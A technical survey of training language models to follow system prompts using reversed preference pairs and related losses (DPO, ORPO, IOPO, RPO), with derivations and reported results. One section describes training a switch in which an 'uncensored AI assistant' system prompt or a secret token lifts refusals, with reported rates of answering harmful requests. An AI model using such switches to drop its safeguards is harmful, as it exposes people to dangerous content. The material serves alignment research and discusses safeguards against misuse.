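For DPO and ORPO, a short calculation shows what reversal does. Both apply $-\log\sigma$ to a margin, which is positive when the model favours the chosen reply. Write $M$ for the margin of A over B. A model that ignores the system prompt has the same $M$ under $s_1$ and $s_0$. Its loss is $-\log\sigma(M)$ on the copy where A is the chosen reply and $-\log\sigma(-M)$ on the copy where B is. The average of the two is

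$$\tfrac12\big[-\log\sigma(M)-\log\sigma(-M)\big]=\tfrac12\log\big(2+e^{M}+e^{-M}\big)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\log 4=\log 2\approx 0.693$$

The inequality holds because $e^{M}+e^{-M}$ is at least 2, with equality only when $M=0$. A model with the same margin under both prompts therefore does best with no preference. If it strongly prefers A, say with $M=4$, its loss is 0.018 on one copy and 4.018 on the other, for an average of 2.018. A model with a margin of 4 under $s_1$ and −4 under $s_0$ has an average loss of 0.018.

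Most models fall somewhere in between. If the margin of A over B is $M_1$ under $s_1$ and $M_0$ under $s_0$, then, because $-\log\sigma$ is a convex function,

$$\text{average loss}\;\ge\;\log\!\big(1+e^{-(M_1-M_0)/2}\big)$$

The loss can therefore fall below 0.693 only if $M_1$ is greater than $M_0$, which means the system prompt moves the model in the right direction. An average loss of 0.3 requires $M_1-M_0$ to be at least 2.1. The two sides of the inequality are equal when $M_1=-M_0$, so, for a given difference, the loss is lowest when the model has no general leaning towards either reply.

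In DPO the margin also involves the frozen copy:

$$M(s)=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(A\mid s,x)}{\pi_\theta(B\mid s,x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid s,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid s,x)}\right]$$

If neither logarithm changes with $s$, the margin is the same under both prompts and the floor holds as above. In practice, the frozen copy is usually a chat model that already follows system prompts to some extent. Suppose it gives A 5 more units of log-probability than B under $s_1$, and B 5 more than A under $s_0$, while the trained model gives A and B equal log-probability under both. With $\beta=0.1$, the margins are −0.5 and 0.5, each in the wrong direction, and the average loss is 0.974. DPO thus penalises a model for losing the responsiveness it started with. But if the frozen copy responds to the prompts the wrong way round, a model could get a loss slightly below 0.693 just by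 ignoring them.

The loss in a DPO run also starts at 0.693. If it stays there on reversed pairs, the model has learned nothing about the system prompt from them.

ORPO has no frozen reference model, so its margin is just the log odds ratio $z$, which is the same under both prompts if the model ignores the system prompt. Such a model's odds-ratio penalty, averaged over the two copies of a reversed pair, therefore can't fall below 0.693. Its total loss can keep falling, because each reply is the chosen one in one of the two copies and the SFT term raises the probability of both. For example, if the model raises the average log-probability of both replies from −1.0 to −0.5, its total loss with $\lambda=0.1$ falls from 1.069 to 0.569, while the penalty stays at 0.693. A developer who trains with ORPO on reversed pairs should therefore plot the penalty separately.

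The SFT term also slightly favors using the system prompt. A model that ignores it has to divide its probability between A and B. The two probabilities add up to at most one, so the average of $-\log\pi_\theta$ over the two replies is at least $\log 2$. But ORPO divides this by the length of the reply, which reduces the minimum to 0.007 for replies of 100 tokens. The penalty's minimum is ten times as large, 0.069, even at $\lambda=0.1$.

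The calculation doesn't show which part of the system prompt the model responds to. *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to train a model to give detailed answers to medical questions when the system prompt contains a secret key, and to refuse them otherwise. The key is a string of ten random tokens, so the model only needs to learn to recognise that string. Similarly, a model trained on a single pair of opposite prompts might learn to respond only to one word that distinguishes them. Only tests with new system prompts can rule this out.

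### Two opposite safety settings

*Configurable Safety Tuning of Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Gallego, 2024) applied reversed pairs to safety. A language model wrote an uncensored answer to each request, then criticised it and rewrote it as a harmless one. Under a system prompt for a harmless assistant, the rewritten answer was chosen and the original rejected. Under the prompt "You are an uncensored AI assistant", the preference was reversed, so the second half of the data needed no new replies or labels.

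Gallego trained two small open models, OpenHermes 7B and SOLAR 10.7B, with DPO on these pairs. For comparison, Gallego also trained each model on the same replies using only the harmless prompt. The test gave the models harmful requests, each under both prompts, and GPT-4 classified whether each reply matched the prompt used. The scores are the share of replies that matched.

| Model and training | Harmless prompt | Uncensored prompt |
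|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B, untrained | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| OpenHermes 7B, one-sided DPO | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| OpenHermes 7B, reversed pairs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SOLAR 10.7B, untrained | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| SOLAR 10.7B, one-sided DPO | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| SOLAR 10.7B, reversed pairs | 1.00 | 0.96 |

One-sided training produced the fixed preference described above. Both models became safer under the harmless prompt, but they also refused almost everything under the uncensored prompt, which they had usually followed before training and had never seen during it. Reversal removed this side effect without making the models less safe under the harmless prompt.

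In a further experiment, Gallego added a public dataset in which the model has to answer either as an honest AI assistant or as a described character. OpenHermes trained with reversed safety pairs averaged 0.98 across the four kinds of prompt, against 0.85 untrained and 0.74 after one-sided DPO. SOLAR averaged 0.96 with reversed pairs, 0.67 untrained and 0.72 after one-sided DPO. Nearly all of the difference between the two training methods came from the uncensored prompt. On the character prompts, SOLAR scored 0.94 with either method. General knowledge and reasoning did not decline, as the average over four standard benchmarks rose from 66.2 to 68.6 for OpenHermes and stayed at about 74 for SOLAR.

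The measurements are too noisy to justify two decimal places. The same untrained SOLAR model followed the uncensored prompt 65% of the time in the first experiment and 38% in the second. A swing of that size could explain the difference between 0.96 and 1.00, but not the fall from 0.85 to 0.12. The GPT-4 classifier is a smaller concern because it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 99.2% on held-out replies, and a refusal is easy to tell from a harmful answer. The main weakness is that Gallego tested safety with the same two system prompts used in training, so a model that had only learned to recognise the word "uncensored" would have done just as well.

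### Graded settings

Real configurations are rarely opposites, so *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (Gallego, June 2025) extended the method to matters of degree. It starts with a rubric, a written list of criteria for some quality such as unconventional style. A strong teacher model receives the rubric and a writing task and is asked to write a reply that would earn a given score. The teacher also condenses each combination of rubric and score into a system prompt of two or three sentences. For a film review, one prompt asks for fragmented, illogical text and another for clear, conventional prose. Each review is the chosen reply under its own prompt and the rejected reply under the other.

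The method depends on the teacher being able to deliberately write replies that score poorly on the rubric. Gallego tested this with DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. The two models averaged 14 and 23 out of 100, respectively, when asked for a low score, and 96 and 98 when asked for an extremely high one. They scored 80 and 71 with no rubric, so ordinary sampling would have produced few low-scoring replies.

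The training set covered four rubrics and three target levels with only 900 examples. Gallego trained five models on it with DPO for a single pass, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score their replies to test tasks. A reply counted as correct if its score fell in the range for the level set in the system prompt. The ranges were up to 40 for low, above 40 and up to 92.5 for moderate, and above 92.5 for extremely high. The accuracy of Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, rose from 0.60 to 0.83. The other four models started between 0.52 and 0.68 and finished between 0.76 and 0.78.

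Some of the models already varied their responses with the setting before training. For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, the rank correlation between the requested level and the judge's score was 0.92 before training and 0.93 after. Its responses already shifted in the right direction when the prompt changed, and training mostly adjusted how far they shifted. For Mistral-Nemo, the correlation rose from 0.74 to 0.93.

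Gallego compared the trained models only with untrained ones, so it is unclear how much of this improvement comes from reversal. Imitating the teacher's replies might have produced much of it. The test also reused the system prompts from training, and an LLM judge had to make distinctions as fine as whether a review scored 92 or 93 for absurdity.

Both of these studies used DPO. Hong and colleagues trained ORPO on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, which don't repeat pairs with the labels swapped. The floor on the odds-ratio penalty gives good reason to expect reversed pairs to work with ORPO too. Safety levels and writing styles also affect whole replies, and ORPO's length-averaged penalty responds best to such differences. It is harder to predict how sharply an ORPO model would switch when the system prompt changes, because the SFT term dominates at small $\lambda$.

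### New configurations

In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained on a much wider range of system prompts. They sorted risky content into eight categories, such as violence and privacy violations. Each configuration permits one of the 256 possible subsets of these categories, and ten hand-written templates turn the subsets into 2,560 system prompts. They matched every training request with some configurations that allow it and some that forbid it.

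Zhang and colleagues then scored the replies with penalty points and preferred those with fewer. A reply gets 0.1 points for each permitted risk it contains, 3 for each forbidden risk and 1 for failing to address the request. If the configuration permits violence, a full answer containing violence gets 0.1 points and is preferred to a refusal, which gets 1. If the configuration forbids violence, the same answer gets 3 points and the refusal is preferred. The preference reverses without anyone writing an opposite prompt. The replies are less closely matched than in strict reversed pairs, because Zhang and colleagues generated new ones for each configuration.

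They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 122,000 such pairs, using SFT followed by DPO, and left three categories (weapons, drugs and sexual content) out of the training data. They scored each reply by multiplying its helpfulness, from 0 to 1, by +1 if it respected the configuration and by −1 if it didn't. On familiar configurations, the trained model averaged 0.408, compared with 0.217 for the original model with five worked examples in its prompt. On configurations involving the three omitted categories, the averages were 0.293 and 0.141. Much of the improvement carried over to the new categories, although these test prompts used the same kind of template as the training prompts.

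A harder test used five detailed policies written by red-teaming specialists, who probe models for failures. The policy for a game studio, for example, allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. A human annotator judged 77% of the trained model's replies helpful and within the policy, and 8% helpful but in violation of it.

The range of configurations may matter more than the reversal. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) kept the reply fixed and changed the policy, training a reward model to rate the same reply under a strict and a lenient version of a rule. A model that ignores the policy gives both the same rating, so its loss cannot fall below 0.693, as with reversed pairs. They also used another model to write rules for particular conversations, including rules that turn an acceptable reply into a violation.

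Jiang and colleagues tested whether the model could spot violations of the specialists' five policies. When trained on both the strict and lenient pairs and the invented rules, it had an F1 score of 0.946. Without the invented rules, it scored 0.815, almost the same as the 0.814 the original Llama model scored before this training. The strict and lenient pairs forced the model to use the policy, but the training data also had to include a wide variety of rules for this to work on policies the model had not seen. The experiment concerned a reward model, but the same may well be true of training a chat model on reversed pairs.

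Even the full model still relied partly on common norms. It gave replies that broke one rule an average unsafe rating of 0.843. Deleting the rule from the policy lowered the rating by only 0.125, while replacing it with an explicit permission lowered it by 0.708. A developer who wants to allow something is therefore better off explicitly permitting it than just omitting the rule against it.

### Should safety have a switch?

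If a system prompt can turn a safety setting on, it can also turn it off. When the system prompt called it uncensored, Gallego's OpenHermes model answered 85% of the harmful requests in the first test before training and all of them afterward. The 2025 study acknowledges the potential for misuse and calls for robust safeguards, but anyone who downloads an open model can write its system prompt.

The case for configurability is that no single standard suits everyone. Zhang and colleagues say that game developers need violent language and that people who run harassment training need to discuss discriminatory remarks. Liu and colleagues make a similar argument for licensed doctors. They add that training a separate model for each group is expensive, and that an external filter would block too much because a single answer can mix restricted and public knowledge. Configurations can also make a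 model stricter. When Zhang and colleagues gave their model the policy of a publisher in the Arab and Islamic regions and asked for a story about someone opening a bar, the character served juice, coffee and tea.

A switch in the system prompt adds little to what a determined attacker can already do. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to generate their training data, which removed most of its refusals and barely changed its general chat score. But fine-tuning takes data, money and some skill, so the switch matters most for people who can change a sentence in the system prompt but wouldn't train a model.

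One safeguard is to control who writes the prompt. Zhang and colleagues propose that only authorised users, such as a company's safety experts, submit configurations. The provider would review each one and give end users access only to the configured model. This can work for a model that runs on the provider's servers, but not for one that anyone can download.

Another approach is to keep the switch secret. In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to respond to three random strings in its system prompt. One is for safe and constructive replies, one for refusals and one for unfiltered replies that developers can use in internal testing. They used SFT alone, with three replies to each request. The model gave the requested type of reply 96% of the time in constructive mode, 89%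 in refusal mode and 68% in unfiltered mode. In a version trained on both English and Chinese data, replacing the string with a random one lowered the safety score on English tests from 97 to 91 out of 100, still well above the original model's 78. The model therefore stays fairly safe when someone guesses the wrong string, but the protection disappears if the string leaks.

A third option is to make only part of the behaviour configurable. In *Beyond Static Alignment*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check each request first against a fixed list of grave risks, such as child sexual exploitation and biological weapons, and only then against the developer's own policy. The training data include policies that permit something on the fixed list, with replies that refuse anyway. When a policy permitted a request that triggered the fixed list, 99.4% of the replies were safe on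 the group's own test set and 83.3% on the specialists' five policies, though the second figure is based on few requests. The model's adherence to the fixed list is also only learned behaviour, although Si and colleagues call the list non-overridable.

They also used SFT for this. With preference pairs, a developer could build a similar floor by choosing which pairs to reverse. For a request about biological weapons, the refusal would be the chosen reply under both $s_1$ and $s_0$. A model can get both copies right while ignoring the system prompt, which is what the developer wants for these requests.

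## How are the pairs made, and what does each way of making them teach?

Few datasets consist of reversed pairs. Researchers usually start with a system prompt and a reply that follows it, then look for a bad reply to pair with the good one. The source of the bad reply matters because training reinforces every consistent difference between the chosen and rejected replies, even those unrelated to the system prompt. If the rejected replies also tend to be clumsy, the model can lower its loss just by learning to write fluently.

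### A weaker model's reply

The simplest source of bad replies is a weaker model. Mu and colleagues used one to build the DPO pairs in RealGuardrails, their dataset of system prompts from real assistants. They collected prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store and from HuggingChat, a free chat site, discarded those without testable rules, and kept 1,850 for training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the guardrails in each prompt and wrote user messages that either fit or conflicted with them. GPT-4o wrote the chosen replies, and each rejected reply was the worst of three from Mistral 7B, a much smaller model. This produced 9,968 pairs.

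One of the prompts casts the model as Carlos the Duck, who may express himself only in quacks and actions. The user orders Carlos to speak English and reveal his true identity. If GPT-4o quacks and Mistral explains itself in English, the pair teaches the rule. But the two models also differ in vocabulary, formatting and accuracy, and those differences recur throughout the dataset, while the quacking rule applies only to Carlos. A model that learned only to sound like GPT-4o could rank most of the pairs correctly without using the system prompt. Picking the worst of three replies makes it more likely that the reply breaks a rule, but also that it is bad in other ways.

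A developer can test for this shortcut by replacing the system prompts in held-out pairs with unrelated ones. If the trained model still favours the GPT-4o replies by the same margin, it has learned their style.

If one model writes both replies, they don't differ in authorship. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) did this for the DPO baseline in *IOPO*. They gave Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a large open model from Alibaba, an instruction and a good answer, and asked it for an answer that complied less well with the constraints. The two replies then differ mostly in compliance. Deliberately bad answers may still have features in common, though, such as breaking rules more blatantly than a model would by accident, and a model that learns to avoid blatant violations may keep making subtle ones.

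### A good reply to a different system prompt

The rejected reply can be a good answer to a different system prompt. In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called Multifaceted Collection in which every rejected reply is of this kind. They took about 66,000 user instructions from existing preference datasets. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo generated three different sets of values that a user might hold, covering style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. It then turned each set into a system prompt and wrote a reply for that prompt. In each pair, the chosen reply is the one written for the system prompt shown, and the rejected reply is one of the other two.

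In one example, the user wants a Python function that reports which of two strings is longer. The system prompt describes a mentor who shows people with basic programming knowledge several ways to solve a problem. The chosen reply gives a one-line function and then a more informative version. A reply written for a code-only system prompt might contain only the first function, and it would be rejected here even though it answers the question.

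GPT-4 Turbo wrote all the replies, so a general preference for its style doesn't help a model tell the chosen reply from the rejected one. A preference for long or short replies doesn't help either, as long as the choice of system prompt is arbitrary. Lee and colleagues made one pair per instruction, but three system prompts with three replies allow six, or about 394,000 pairs in all. In that larger set, any two replies to the same instruction would be paired twice, with opposite labels, and no new replies would be needed.

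The weakness is that the replies differ in many ways at once. A model can often pick the right one by matching its wording to the system prompt, for example by linking "mentor" to a patient explanation. The model has to use the system prompt to do this, and the pairs are probably good training for personas and styles. They are poor at teaching a word limit or a ban on one topic, because the right choice rarely depends on a single rule. Some rejected replies may also suit the system prompt quite well, since no step in the construction checks that they violate it.

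### A reply written with some rules removed

Researchers can make pairs that differ in whether they follow particular rules by deleting those rules from the prompt before the model answers. In *MuSC*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) split an instruction into its constraints, drop some at random, and recombine the rest. The model being trained then answers both versions. Its reply to the full instruction is the chosen one, and its reply to the shortened instruction is the rejected one. The Persona IF data for Tulu 3, a family of open models from 2024, includes rejected replies of the same kind.

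Suppose the cold-email prompt requires a neutral tone and the shortened version omits that requirement. Given the shortened version, the model might write an excited sales pitch about the same product to the same prospect. That reply violates the full prompt, and it differs from the chosen reply mainly in tone.

The method needs no stronger model and no judge, but it works only for rules that the model follows when told to and breaks otherwise. If the model writes in a neutral tone without being told to, the two replies don't really differ, and if it can't keep the tone neutral even when told to, the chosen reply breaks the rule too.

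Huang, Liu and colleagues compared MuSC with Self-Reward, a method in which the model writes several replies to one instruction and grades them itself. They argue that such replies are too similar to provide a useful contrast, and that the model is a poor judge of its own work. On FollowBench, a test of instructions with several constraints, Llama 3 8B Instruct satisfied every constraint 62.4% of the time before training, 61.2% after Self-Reward and 66.7% after MuSC. With GPT-4 as the judge, Self-Reward still reached only 62.2%, which suggests that the similarity of the replies was the larger problem.

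A model trained on these pairs could learn to write longer replies instead of learning to follow the constraints, since a reply that has to satisfy more constraints may be longer. This doesn't seem to have happened. On a general chat benchmark, the average length of Llama's replies only rose from 1,702 to 1,708 with MuSC, compared with 1,824 with Self-Reward.

Part of MuSC's gain may come from its loss, a version of DPO that weights tokens differently. A token's weight, capped at 2, depends on how the model's uncertainty at that point changes when the constraints are removed. This is meant to concentrate training on the few words where a constraint makes a difference. ORPO needs something like this more than DPO does, because ORPO averages over length.

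### One reply and two prompts

All these constructions need two replies, but Pham, Sun and Iyyer (2024), in *Suri*, kept a single good text and changed the instruction. They wanted to train a model to write texts of several thousand words that satisfy about ten constraints, and they considered it infeasible to collect enough comparisons between such texts. A person comparing two of them has to check whether each section follows the instructions while also judging coherence and detail.

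The pairs start from 20,000 human-written texts, including fan fiction, books and web pages, each between 2,048 and 5,024 words long. GPT-4 Turbo read each text and wrote an instruction that could have produced it, with a main goal and a list of constraints. It then edited every constraint just enough for the text to violate it. For example, it changed a constraint asking for a first-person perspective to ask for third person.

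Their loss, called Instructional ORPO or I-ORPO, is the ORPO loss with the contrast moved from the reply to the prompt. Write $s_w$ for the correct constraints, $s_l$ for the corrupted ones and $y$ for the human text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{I-ORPO}} = -\,\bar{\ell}_\theta(y\mid s_w,x) \;+\; \lambda\left(-\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y\mid s_w,x)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y\mid s_l,x)}\right)\right)$$

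Here $x$ is the main goal, which stays the same. Pham and colleagues put the constraints in the user's message, but the formula applies equally to constraints in a system prompt.

The penalty falls when the text becomes more probable under the correct constraints than under the corrupted ones. A model that ignores the constraints gives the text the same odds under both, so its penalty is always 0.693. With ordinary pairs, such a model can score below 0.693 unless each pair has a second copy with the labels reversed. Here no second copy is needed, because the same text appears on both sides of each pair and its style cancels out.

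The model could learn a shortcut based on the wording of the constraints instead of style. The corrupted constraints may be worded in a recognisable way, such as with frequent negations ("Do not include cliffhangers"), and the model could learn to make any text less probable after such wording. It would then distinguish real prompts from fake ones regardless of whether the text obeys them.

Pham and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct on 10,000 of the texts for two passes, with $\lambda = 0.4$ and one constraint in each instruction. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training all the weights didn't work. In a public training log of one such attempt, they noted that the log odds ratio rose about a third of the way through the first pass, as it should. But the probabilities of the correct and corrupted instructions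 also moved apart, which they called "undesirable", and the model wrote poorly after one pass.

One possible cause is that the software included the instruction's tokens in the ratio. The model could then lower the loss by making corrupted instructions less probable, without changing how it writes. Leaving the prompt's tokens out of the loss removes this incentive, although the prompt's probability can still drift because the same weights produce the probabilities of prompts and replies. Given this log, tracking the probability of the prompts as well as the replies during training seems a useful precaution for anyone contrasting two prompts.

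The I-ORPO model, trained with LoRA, learned the distinction it was trained on. Given a text from the test set and two instructions that differed in their single constraint, it assigned the text a higher probability under the correct instruction 98.4% of the time. A model trained by SFT on the same texts did so 81.2% of the time, and the original Mistral 62.5%. But this did not make the I-ORPO model better at obeying constraints in its own writing. Human annotators checked 30 texts from each model and found that the I-ORPO model fully satisfied 68% of the constraints and the SFT model 67%.

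Annotators still preferred the I-ORPO texts, judging them more coherent in 72% of comparisons and more informative in 73%. They complained that the SFT model repeated ideas and left stories unfinished. It isn't clear that the contrast between instructions caused this, because the SFT model trained on instructions with varying numbers of constraints, while the I-ORPO model trained on instructions with one constraint each.

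Text length may explain why a model could distinguish the instructions so well but follow them no better. Suppose a constraint affects 50 tokens of a 5,000-token text, and the corrupted version lowers the log-probability of each by 2. The total difference of 100 is easy to detect, but averaged over the whole text it is only 0.02. With an average log-probability of −2, ORPO's penalty falls only from 0.693 to about 0.68, so training gives the model little incentive to learn any one constraint in a long text. Replies from a chat assistant are much shorter, so I-ORPO might work better for system prompts than it did in Suri, but that needs testing.

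### Contrasting prompts and replies together

IOPO, short for input-output preference optimization, uses two prompts and two replies in one comparison. In the notation of the previous section, reply A fits system prompt $s_1$ and reply B fits $s_0$. Write $r(s,y)$ for DPO's score, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for reply $y$ under system prompt $s$. The loss that Zhang, Yu and colleagues derive then simplifies to

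$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IOPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(r(s_1,A)+r(s_0,B)-r(s_1,B)-r(s_0,A)\Big)$$

IOPO adds $r$ for the two matching combinations of prompt and reply and subtracts it for the two mismatched ones. If the model makes reply A more probable regardless of the prompt, this adds the same amount to $r(s_1,A)$ and $r(s_0,A)$, which cancel. If it makes all replies less probable after $s_0$, that cancels too. To get the loss below 0.693, the model therefore has to connect the right reply with the right prompt, because favouring a style or recognising corrupted prompts isn't enough.

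But the loss doesn't require the model to rank the replies correctly under each prompt. The expression in brackets equals $M_1 - M_0$, the difference between the margins of A over B under the two prompts. Suppose $M_1$ is 5 and $M_0$ is 1, so the model leans towards A even under $s_0$, where B is right. The IOPO loss is only 0.018, whereas ordinary DPO on the two reversed copies would give an average loss of 0.66, because it penalises the wrong ranking under $s_0$. A developer who uses IOPO should check the two margins separately.

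Zhang, Yu and colleagues started with instructions that had about four constraints on average, and had Qwen2-72B-Instruct add, delete or revise constraints until the original reply no longer complied. The same model wrote a reply to the new instruction and graded it, and they kept only replies with full marks. They then trained two smaller models and tested them on four sets of instructions. TRACE is their own and uses GPT-4o as a judge, while IFEval uses code to check rules such as length limits. ComplexBench combines several types of constraint, and CFBench covers more than 200 real-life scenarios. The table gives results for the first three. Its TRACE column shows how often the model satisfied every constraint in instructions that had several.

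| Model and training | TRACE | IFEval | ComplexBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B, untrained | 54.5 | 51.6 | 68.1 |
| Qwen2 7B, DPO with deliberately worse replies | 67.2 | 52.7 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2 7B, contrasting prompts only | 66.7 | 55.1 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2 7B, contrasting replies under both prompts | 67.1 | 56.7 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2 7B, IOPO | 68.9 | 59.9 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 52.9 | 74.3 | 63.2 |
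| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO with deliberately worse replies | 69.2 | 71.5 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, contrasting prompts only | 69.6 | 77.3 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, contrasting replies under both prompts | 69.0 | 77.9 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOPO | 70.7 | 78.2 | 71.8 |

Contrasting the two replies under both prompts amounts to DPO on reversed pairs. It beat DPO with deliberately worse replies by 4.0 points for Qwen and 6.4 for Llama on IFEval, the only one of the three tests where code checks the rules. The two methods scored almost the same on TRACE and ComplexBench. For Llama, DPO with deliberately worse replies lowered the IFEval score, while reversed pairs raised it.

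IOPO then improves on reversed pairs by 0.3 to 3.2 points across all six results in the table, but each difference is small for tests of this size. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a score near 57% has a standard error of about 2 points. IOPO also needs about twice the memory of DPO, and training took 34 hours instead of 26. Zhang, Yu and colleagues recommend a lighter version that omits half of the comparisons. It uses about 1.5 times the memory of DPO and scores half a point lower than full IOPO on average. These prompts put the constraints in the user's instruction, so the experiment tests rule-following in general and is only indirect evidence about system prompts.

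### When the chosen reply breaks a rule too

Real system prompts contain several rules, and the better of two replies often breaks some of them. Suppose a prompt has six rules, A to F. One reply follows A, B, C and D, and the other follows D, E and F. A judge who counts the rules followed prefers the first reply, four to three. But training on this pair also teaches the model to break E and F, because the chosen reply breaks them and the rejected one follows them.

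This kind of label noise is common. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sampled five replies from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 5,000 messages. Only 63% of cases yielded a pair whose chosen reply was at least as good as the rejected one on every constraint. The chosen reply was perfect for 59% of prompts with fewer than five constraints, but for only 23% of those with five or more. Having GPT-4o mini revise the best reply raised these figures to 81% and 28%, so revision helped much less on prompts with more constraints.

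They solve this by changing the prompt to fit the reply. Suppose constraint E limits replies to 200 words and F requires a request for a rating at the end. The first reply has 250 words and no such request, so the new system prompt requires more than 200 words and forbids asking for a rating. The first reply now satisfies all six constraints and the other satisfies only D, so the gap between them has grown from one constraint to five.

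Reverse Preference Optimization (RPO) does the same for the other reply, reversing A, B and C to make a second pair in which that reply is chosen. The two new system prompts differ in exactly the five constraints on which the replies differ. RPO therefore produces reversed pairs from ordinary samples. Its loss is DPO with an extra margin, which requires a wider gap between the replies when they differ on more constraints.

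Huang, Lin and colleagues built their training prompts from descriptions of assistants in the GPT Store. They tested the trained models on SysBench, which uses 500 five-turn conversations to measure how well a model follows its system prompt. The table gives the share of replies that satisfied every constraint.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
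| None | 55.9 | 68.1 | 56.6 | 70.2 |
| DPO | 66.7 | 75.1 | 63.1 | 79.2 |
| RPO | 71.3 | 81.8 | 67.2 | 81.0 |

GPT-4o, then one of the leading models, scored 81.7. On Multi-IF, a test with instructions unlike those in training, DPO left Llama 8B's average score unchanged at 66.7, and RPO raised it to 69.2.

Most of RPO's improvement over DPO seems to come from rewriting the prompts. RPO had 20,000 pairs in the main comparison and DPO had 5,000, but the extra data doesn't explain the gain. With 5,000 pairs each, Llama 8B still scored 70.9 with RPO and 66.7 with DPO. RPO's extra margin explains only part of the gain, since RPO without it reached 69.8.

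Reversing a rule correctly can be difficult because the new rule has to cover every reply that breaks the old one. For example, the reverse of "replies must end with an exclamation mark" is that they must not, but GPT-4o mini sometimes wrote that they must end with a full stop. A reply ending in a question mark breaks both of those rules. In a manual check of 500 reversals, 85.2% were perfect, 4.0% had slight errors, 8.4% were unacceptable, and 2.4% came from rules with no clear opposite, such as "The target audience is high school girls". The instructions for the reversing model also wrongly give "at most three" as the opposite of "at least three", although a reply with exactly three satisfies both.

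Some rules shouldn't be reversed even when reversing them is easy. One example constraint from Huang, Lin and colleagues tells a medical assistant to send users with heart attack symptoms to a proper hospital. Reversing it would train the model to withhold that advice. If the chosen reply breaks such a rule, a developer can delete the rule from the prompt. The model then learns nothing about the rule from the pair if both replies break it. But a rejected reply that gives the advice would still count as worse for other reasons, so discarding the pair is safer.

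### Checking the labels

RPO and IOPO both require a way to decide which rules a reply has broken. Code can check a word limit or a banned phrase without error, but most rules in a system prompt need judgment, so researchers usually use an LLM judge. Huang, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o mini take the constraints one at a time, repeat each one, explain its reasoning, and only then give a verdict.

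A judge's reliability depends on what it reads. For their benchmark, Mu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a separate set of criteria for each system prompt, with the guardrails marked by hand, and its pass-or-fail verdicts matched their own on 94% of 134 replies. Pham and colleagues asked judges whether texts of several thousand words satisfied a constraint fully, partly or not at all. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators only 39% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 24% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 13%. The annotators found about two thirds of the constraints fully satisfied, so a judge that always answered "satisfied" would have agreed with them more often than any of the three models did. Current models are probably better than these, which date from 2024, but a developer with long replies should compare a judge's labels with people's before relying on them.

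People can also write the pairs themselves. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese video platform Bilibili trained a chat model with 1.9 billion parameters. The team constructed and labelled the DPO pairs for constraints in instructions by hand, and report particular success with length control. For writing tasks, where quality is harder to reduce to rules, they used a reward model to score replies. On their own test, DPO raised the score for following instructions from 2.14 to 2.18 out of 3, and the score for writing from 2.47 to 2.59. The test had just over 300 prompts divided among five categories, so the gain in following instructions, where the pairs were labelled by hand, is too small to mean much.

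### Whose replies, how different and how many

The same Bilibili project shows the risk of using chosen replies that the model would never have written. To teach the model to refuse unsafe requests, Li and colleagues first used human-written refusals as the chosen replies. The model began to refuse too often and lost other abilities. They then added a system prompt telling the model to refuse, and used its own refusals as the chosen replies. Training on these taught the model to decline unsafe requests without the side effects.

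They attribute the difference to perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to the model. The human refusals had high perplexity, so DPO had to change the model a great deal to make them probable. Their example suggests another cause. When asked how to create a computer virus, the human writer apologises for being unable to answer "this question" and invites another, while the model replies that it can't give guidance on creating computer viruses. The human refusal would fit any request, so making it more probable after dangerous questions is likely to make it more probable after harmless ones.

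On-policy replies are not essential, however. Huang, Lin and colleagues report sampling their replies from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, yet training on them also improved the Qwen models, as the table above shows. IOPO's replies all came from a model about ten times larger than the ones it trained. It may be sensible to accept replies from other models but discard chosen replies that are very improbable under the model being trained. This precaution is probably more important for ORPO than for DPO, because ORPO's SFT term raises the chosen reply's probability at full strength, with no frozen copy of the model to limit how far training moves it.

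Huang, Lin and colleagues tested the effect of contrast more directly by training Llama 8B on three sets of 5,000 RPO pairs that differed only in how many constraints separated the two replies. The trained model satisfied the whole system prompt 67.7% of the time with one constraint, 70.3% with two, and 69.9% with three or more. Larger contrasts therefore worked slightly better, although a minimal contrast should in principle show the model exactly which rule matters. Suri and IOPO are both designed to use small edits to the prompt.

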